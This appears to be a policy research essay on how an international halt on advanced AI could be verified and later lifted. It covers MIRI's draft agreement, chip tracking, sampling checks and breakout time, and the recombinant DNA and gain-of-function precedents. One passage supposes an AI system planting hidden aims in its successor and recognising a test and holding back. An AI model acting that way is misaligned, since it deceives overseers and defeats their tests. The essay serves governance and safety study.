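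An evaluator at one site can't see work at another, and may come to depend on the staff for explanations. Automating research makes secret projects even harder to detect. A project that needs hundreds of experts is hard to keep secret because any of them might talk. If AI agents do most of the research, the project needs fewer people, so interviews and whistleblowers are less likely to expose it.

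### Finding chips and data centres

MIRI's draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) to be in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to list their clusters, would update the list at least every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

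The 16-chip limit is consistent with the limits on training. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, but two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model unnoticed, but would need a very long time to train a prohibited one.

Large clusters of chips are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its buildings and power consumption, and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect clusters below 100 to be very difficult to find. For those, officials would need sales records, police work, whistleblowers and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that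 print the most advanced circuits.

If evidence pointed to a secret site, the draft would give inspectors access within 24 hours, but only with unanimous approval from an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of a site on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own satellites and spies. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to improve their monitoring of foreign data centres, partly because governments may need an agreement before better technology is ready.

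### Checks on what chips are doing

Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are computing, but meters can record a data centre's power use and network traffic, which differ between kinds of work. Governments could also limit the speed of connections between chips. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would let a company serve customers but not train a large model.

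Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of a data centre's jobs and check whether the results match what the operator declared. If 5% of jobs are forbidden, a sample of 100 has an over 99% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^100). If only 0.5% are forbidden, the chance falls to 39%, and inspectors would have to rerun about 600 jobs to raise it to 95%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.5% of the computing power is equivalent to 500 chips, about 30 times as many as MIRI's draft would let anyone keep undeclared.

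Rerunning a job is also difficult because an AI model can give slightly different results each time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines ways to control this variation and to detect hardware that a manufacturer or a state has secretly altered.

Chips could eventually carry tamper-resistant checks. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would take another two to five years to develop checks that could withstand tampering by a capable state afraid of being caught. Weaker versions might be possible within months. Adding checks to existing chips could take one or two more years, provided officials already knew where the chips were.

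IFP considers none of these technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first design for the whole system, but its author wants critics to find flaws on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. One suggestion in an online discussion of the paper is to first verify how companies run models, and to audit new models after training until inspectors can verify the training itself.

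However, much of this work is meant to distinguish training a model from running one, and an acceleration warning requires a finer distinction. The same model on the same chips might repair a customer's website and then improve its successor's training code, and power meters and slow cables would not reveal the difference. Inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, which means reading its instructions or having a trusted AI system read them.

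Scher and colleagues wrote that verifying how people use existing models is much harder than verifying that nobody trains new ones, and that models able to automate much of AI research would require more invasive controls. In August 2025 they didn't think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter. That assumption no longer looks safe now that Anthropic has announced that it met its threshold for automated research. The checks in the draft could support a ban on large training runs, but they would be too weak for a rule that let companies run their best models for everything except AI research.

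### How long MIRI's halt would last

MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), proposes that governments build an "off switch" before they need it. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI worldwide. It could have several levels, so that governments could stop some activities and allow others.

The agenda describes up to three stages. If an AI system threatened immediate harm, governments would deal with that first. A short pause of months to years would follow, so they could set up monitoring and negotiate. The last stage is a moratorium that could continue for "years, decades, or centuries". Governments would permit more activities as understanding improved, and could lift the moratorium once they had justified confidence that further development wouldn't cause a catastrophe. According to the agenda,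 researchers don't yet have even a theoretical plan for gaining that confidence.

The draft agreement has no end date. Its members would review it every three years, and a country could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record of success over several years.
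- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious development project is under global monitoring.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

Most of these conditions are about safeguards. Verification is part of the last two, but it wouldn't end the halt by itself. Its main purpose is to keep countries in the agreement and let them use existing AI while researchers work on safety.

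The halt could also end because verification fails. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned the agreement, the controls would end for lack of trust, even though AI would be as dangerous as before.

Even successful verification can't guarantee that an agreement survives. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018. The off-switch agenda cites the deal as an agreement that a halt would have to outlast.

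### Breakout time

Inspectors only have to discover cheating early enough for governments to stop it, not make it impossible. Governments have to act within the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to reach a dangerous capability. The Iran deal used the same idea and aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

Suppose a hidden AI project needs 12 months to finish, inspectors take four months to detect it, and governments take another three to shut it down. That leaves a margin of five months, so officials could reasonably replace a blanket halt with a narrower rule.

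Now suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same capability to a third. If the project has the same chips and its length depends on how much computing it needs, it takes only four months. Inspectors discover it on the day it succeeds, and governments respond three months too late.

If the computing power needed falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the margin disappears within about six months.

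| Months after the rule begins | Months the project needs | Months to detect and stop it | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 7 | −0.1 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 7 | −3.0 |

The inspectors in this example are as good at the end as at the beginning. The criterion was met when the rule began but stopped being met later because the hidden project became easier.

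A single invention can have the same effect with much less warning. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. A similar advance would shorten the 12-month project to less than two months.

Detection time is uncertain too. If inspectors usually take four months but sometimes take nine, some 12-month projects will succeed even before algorithms improve.

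Officials could restore the original margin by cutting the chips available to a hidden project by two-thirds. In MIRI's draft, this would mean lowering the limit for undeclared clusters from 16 chips to about five, and then to two a year later. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that governments could monitor them or should try. They would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well as the use of chips. Restricting research is much more intrusive, and it is hard to enforce because a few people with common equipment can develop an idea for a better algorithm.

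Destroying AI chips and the factories that make them would give far more time, because a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues reject this option because it would sacrifice the benefits of existing AI and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips well enough.

Officials have to keep verifying compliance after they replace the halt with narrower controls. MIRI's draft would have new models tested regularly to see whether the limits need tightening. The head of its technical body could change some limits immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, both the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change. A government that relied on verification would also need a plan for restoring the halt if checks began to fail.

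Officials could set the standard using a contest like the one IFP has proposed. Teams would receive small clusters of AI chips, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. A government could announce that it would replace a halt once inspectors had caught, say, 95 of 100 hidden computing jobs within a month. It could repeat the test every six months with the latest algorithms. The contest would measure how well inspectors monitor declared chips, but not whether a state had hidden others.

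### Inspection and secrets

Companies and governments have good reasons not to let inspectors in. An inspector who can verify a training run may also learn how to copy it, and military data centres hold secrets unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the downsides of their agreement. Security measures that keep thieves out of an AI company also make it harder for other countries to see what the company is doing.

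One reply is that inspectors need only a small part of the information. A meter could report the type of work without revealing the data. A trusted AI system could examine confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased. IFP describes both methods, but neither is ready, and both sides would have to trust the equipment. A check that lets a rival switch off chips remotely could also be used as a weapon.

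Governments have accepted checks on sensitive technology before. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades under confidentiality rules, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share flight data from missile tests. MIRI's draft agreement would let inspectors read training code and data on site but forbid them to take away copies or storage devices. Sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

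The draft doesn't fully resolve the conflict. It would prevent countries from gaining access to models they hadn't trained, unless the owner agreed. But it would also require the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. Each government would want that information to verify the other's compliance, but would have reason to fear what the other might learn. The problem is worse for a rule about AI research, because the records that show whether a company is complying also describe its most valuable ideas.

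## Lifting controls when the threat model changes

Officials might also lift a control because they learn that the danger is smaller than they feared, even if the technology has not changed and nobody has built a new safeguard. P, the level of capability that protection covers, is an estimate. It falls if officials find a new route to harm, and rises if they find that a feared route is blocked, in which case they may no longer need the control.

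The closest precedent is recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different species. Biologists could not unlearn it, and they used it more every year. Even so, American officials relaxed most of their rules on it between 1978 and 1982.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Other biologists objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. Researchers then found an enzyme that cut DNA, leaving ends that would stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that when a speaker described the enzyme at a conference in June 1973, someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH),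 the main American funder of medical research, while the agency wrote and revised the rules for such experiments.

A year later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) called for a moratorium. They asked scientists everywhere to defer only two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

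They also said when the moratorium could end. Scientists should wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or had developed adequate methods to stop the molecules from spreading, so either a better threat model or adequate safeguards would have been enough. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed.

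About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for it, said it should end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

No one knew much more about the hazards than before, so the scientists relied mainly on the second condition. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that most work should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. At the lowest of four levels, researchers had to wear lab coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. The scientists also planned to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They continued to defer a few experiments,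 including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms. They called all the risk ratings interim and expected to revise them up or down.

### What containment achieved and what evidence achieved

In June 1976, NIH turned the agreement into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, as Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. In a P4 laboratory, scientists handled everything through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of E. coli that laboratories had grown since the 1920s.

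The rules made it harder to find out whether they were necessary, because they restricted the experiments that could have shown how dangerous the technique was. *Trust in Science* explains that containment offered a way around this problem by letting researchers study the danger without exposing the public to it.

The best-known test of this kind used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH wanted to put its DNA into E. coli and see whether the bacteria could infect mice. An opponent sued to block the study in May 1977 and lost in March 1978. The results, published in *Science* in 1979, showed that live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect mice. Some other forms of the recombinant DNA could infect them, but much less readily than the virus itself.

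By then, expert opinion had shifted. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Much of this was new only to the molecular biologists. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson regrets that the people who wrote the rules had not consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passed its DNA to other gut bacteria. A threat model can therefore be wrong because the people who made it did not consult the relevant experts, and consulting them takes fewer resources than running an experiment.

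The relaxation came in steps, which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, sets out for Congress.

| Date | Change to the NIH guidelines |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemptions for the safest, and a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 |
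| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory. Most of the original fear had faded by then, but the committee still wanted some experiments reviewed in advance.

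A clean safety record doesn't by itself show why nothing went wrong. Suppose biologists had thought there was a 10% chance that the technique was seriously dangerous. Suppose also that, if it was dangerous, they had a 20% chance of seeing harm by 1979 with strict containment and a 90% chance without it. Seeing no harm by then would have lowered their estimate to about 8% with strict containment, but to about 1% without it.

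The years after 1978 were more informative than the years before because containment was falling. Talbot reported in 1983 that there had been millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories and no demonstrated hazard. Containment had let research resume in 1975, when nobody knew how dangerous it was, and had made the risky tests tolerable. Evidence from those tests, from infection experts and from the years of looser rules then allowed NIH to reduce containment.

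But K-12 was itself a kind of barrier, because it survives poorly outside the laboratory. The evidence showed only that the technique was safe in a weak host, and NIH continued to treat work with dangerous pathogens more strictly.

The revision also took longer than the evidence required. Fredrickson thought the 1976 guidelines needed changes within six months, but they barely changed for two and a half years because NIH had not written a procedure for revising them. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the whole episode set research back by two or three years at most.

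### The gain-of-function pause

A second halt in biology ended without much change in the threat model. Some gain-of-function experiments make a virus more transmissible or more deadly so that scientists can study how it might evolve. In October 2014, the United States stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS, after a series of safety breaches with anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*).

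The government had said the funding pause would last until it adopted a new policy. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for deciding which proposals to fund. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) cites that framework as the reason for resuming funding, and HHS says that adopting it lifted the pause.

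A federal advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. But officials lifted the pause in 2017 because they had a review framework, even though an altered flu virus was as dangerous as it had been in 2014. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts welcomed the framework, though some thought it left key questions open, such as how to publish results responsibly.

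This sort of condition is easy to apply because anyone can check whether a government has adopted a policy, but it is only loosely connected to the danger. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House replaced the existing oversight policy, which it was given 120 days to do. The deadline passed that September without a new policy. The suspension had no other end date, so the delay prolonged it regardless of what the research might have shown.

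### What would change the threat from automated AI research

Before people can change a threat model, they have to state clearly what they fear. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six AI capabilities that should trigger costly safeguards, including the ability to automate AI research. He requires a plausible account of how each would cause harm, with a real chance of damage above $100 billion or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion. He expects that further analysis may undermine the case for any of them.

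He also takes into account how people would respond to the first incidents. If criminals used AI for fraud, banks would improve their detection, perhaps before the losses became enormous. A capability can therefore come off the list because society would adapt to it in time.

An acceleration warning covers several routes to harm, and a finding that rules out one may leave the others possible. The findings in the table are examples.

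| Feared route | Finding that would lower the threat | Finding that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up until safeguards can't keep pace | Returns to research clearly below 1 at several companies, with plenty of chips | Returns clearly above 1, or small experiments that reliably predict large ones |
| An AI system plants hidden aims in its successor | Skilled testers repeatedly fail to make this work | One planted aim that survives later training |
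| A small group uses a stolen model to overtake the leaders | Automated research still needs a very large number of chips | A small team matches a leading model with modest equipment |
| One company pulls far ahead of everyone else | Rivals match each gain within months | The leader's advantage grows with each model |

Researchers already estimate the returns in the first row, but their results are still too uncertain to justify lifting anything.

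The second row is closer to the polyoma experiment, because testers would deliberately try to cause the feared event under controlled conditions. Suppose they gave an AI system 300 chances to plant a hidden aim in a small model, and it failed every time. They could then be 95% confident that its success rate was below about 1%. But if the rate was 1% and companies trained 20 successors, the system would have an 18% chance of planting a hidden aim in at least one of them (1 − 0.99^20). The result would also mean little if the system had recognised the test and held back.

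Karnofsky suggests designing "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having an AI model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that fails such a test probably lacks the dangerous capability. If it passes, officials should assume that it may have the capability, because no harder test is available to check.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about bacteria. K-12 was the same organism in 1981 as in 1977, so the Falmouth conclusion still applied to it. A finding that one model can't corrupt its successor does not carry over to a more capable model six months later. Findings about the research process, such as how many chips it needs, may last longer, but a new method could overturn them too.

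Officials can't gather new evidence of this kind during a complete halt, but they could allow contained experiments, as the biologists did. An isolated facility might let AI agents improve small models with a fixed number of chips while outsiders measured how quickly progress slowed. A reassuring result for small models might not hold for the largest systems, just as a result for the laboratory strain K-12 might not hold for other strains of E. coli.

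Carlsmith treats risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast danger, as separate from making AI safe and from restraining its development. A government can be good at one and bad at another. He also expects international bodies to find it much harder to approve further steps than to forbid them, because judging a new system may require countries to share algorithms and other secrets. For the same reason, a reassuring finding by one country might not persuade its rivals.

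### When a revision is convenient

The people who best understand restricted work are often those who want to resume it, which gives them a motive to conclude that it is safe. In the 1970s, molecular biologists and the companies that hoped to sell their discoveries stood to gain from looser rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how scientists connected with the European Molecular Biology Organization coordinated efforts to relax the American guidelines.

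The historian Susan Wright makes a more serious accusation about the risk experiments. Grist, an environmental magazine, reports that the scientists who planned them chose weakened bacteria because these were unlikely to do harm. A participant in the planning meeting said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, but *Science* did publish papers from the polyoma study on both infection and tumours.

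The remark doesn't prove the results wrong. Testing weakened bacteria is a fair way to assess experiments that use them, and decades of later experience support the reassuring conclusion. But such a test provides little evidence about hardier organisms, and the same planners might have chosen an equally gentle test for a dangerous technique. For AI, the equivalent would be testing whether an old model can corrupt its successor and then lifting the controls on a new model.

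OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a recent case. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. In August 2024 OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model a medium risk for persuasion, the highest rating at which it would release a model. The April 2025 version of the framework no longer tracked persuasion.

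OpenAI had narrowed the framework to severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would happen at once or be impossible to undo. This changed which harms counted in the threat model, but OpenAI had not found that its models were unpersuasive. It planned to deal with persuasion through its ordinary rules, including a ban on political campaigning with its models, and by investigating influence operations.

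The change is reasonable to defend because propaganda usually works slowly, other people can answer it, and a framework that tracks everything may divert attention from the worst dangers. But Karnofsky had included persuasion among his six capabilities only four months earlier. His threshold was a dramatic increase in how many people a professional campaign could persuade per dollar.

Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford later measured something close to this. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), they found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If an AI conversation cost a tenth as much as a canvasser's, it would raise nearly 30 times as much per dollar.

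The study shows that AI became much better at persuasion after OpenAI had stopped tracking that ability. This doesn't refute OpenAI's reasoning, since raising money for a charity is far from a catastrophe, and nobody has shown that persuasive AI could cause irreversible harm on the scale the framework requires. But OpenAI set no level of persuasive ability at which it would resume tracking, so evidence that the threat had grown would not automatically lead anyone to reconsider.

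### Protections against convenient revision

Singer's question to Watson is a good test of any revision, and officials could answer it more easily if they had named the relevant evidence in advance. For example, a government that restricted automated AI research because it feared runaway growth could announce that it would lift the restriction if the 90% interval for returns to research lay entirely below 1 at three companies for a year, with no shortage of chips. It should also announce what would make it tighten the rules, such as an interval entirely above 1, because if it listed only reasons to relax them, people would be tempted to keep measuring until they found one.

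Criteria set in advance can't cover everything. In 1974 nobody could have specified the Falmouth findings, and a rigid list might exclude the most important discovery. Officials could allow unexpected evidence but scrutinize it more closely, for example by asking the people who had proposed the control to explain in writing whether it changed their minds.

Someone also has to judge the evidence. NIH's advisory committee at first had only scientists as members. In December 1978 the government expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's safety committee had to include two outsiders to represent the surrounding community. Walters sees theoretical advantages in separating the body that oversees research from the one that funds it, which NIH did not do.

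A committee that includes outsiders can still give in to pressure. Britain's equivalent committee included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and for about two years British policy differed from American policy. After 1978, fear of falling behind foreign competitors helped bring it back into line. For AI, the judges would at least need to own no shares in the companies concerned and have no prospect of working there, which would exclude many of the people best able to understand the evidence. A panel could hear those experts as witnesses without giving them a vote.

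NIH also published its reasons. Its 136-page proposed revision of July 1978 explained why NIH had accepted some changes and rejected others. NIH sent it to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. After that, anyone could propose a change, which NIH had to publish at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in an open meeting. The demanding procedure slowed the first revision, but having an established procedure then let officials change the guidelines about every three months.

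According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the 1978 guidelines also moved the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. Such a shift can matter more than any single finding, because the side with the burden loses when the evidence is unclear. Officials who lift a control on AI research should therefore state whether they have found evidence of safety or have only stopped requiring it.

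### Scientific consensus and public support

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition, would allow the prohibition to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Scientists could reach that consensus because safeguards had improved or because the feared dangers had turned out to be unreal, so the condition allows for a changed threat model without specifying one.

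The first half is testable only if someone defines the question, who votes and what majority is needed. At Asilomar, Berg called for a show of hands on the final statement as the lunch bell rang, and only four or five people opposed it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, objected that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording. A government could do better with a written question and a secret ballot. If 80% of 500 randomly chosen researchers agreed, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so counting opinions accurately would not be difficult.

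Choosing the 500 is harder, because people who build AI systems might answer very differently from people who study their dangers. The question is also much broader than the one at Falmouth, where specialists agreed about a particular bacterium they had studied for years. Nobody has a superintelligence to study, and researchers would have to predict both whether a method would work and how every developer would behave. A consensus on narrower questions, such as whether a specific way of aligning models still works as they become more capable, would be easier to establish and more useful to officials.

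Pollsters can measure public support more directly. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% of American adults wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. But a later poll that showed a majority in favour would be hard to interpret, because people might come to support development after an advertising campaign or a few quiet years, even if the danger hadn't changed.

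Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a slower way to find out what the public would accept. In 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt their higher-risk recombinant DNA research for six months while a review board studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and no member knew anything about the subject beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977. A similar panel could examine the case for lifting a ban on superintelligence. But the Cambridge board spoke for one city about laboratories within its limits, and no national panel could consent on behalf of people in other countries.
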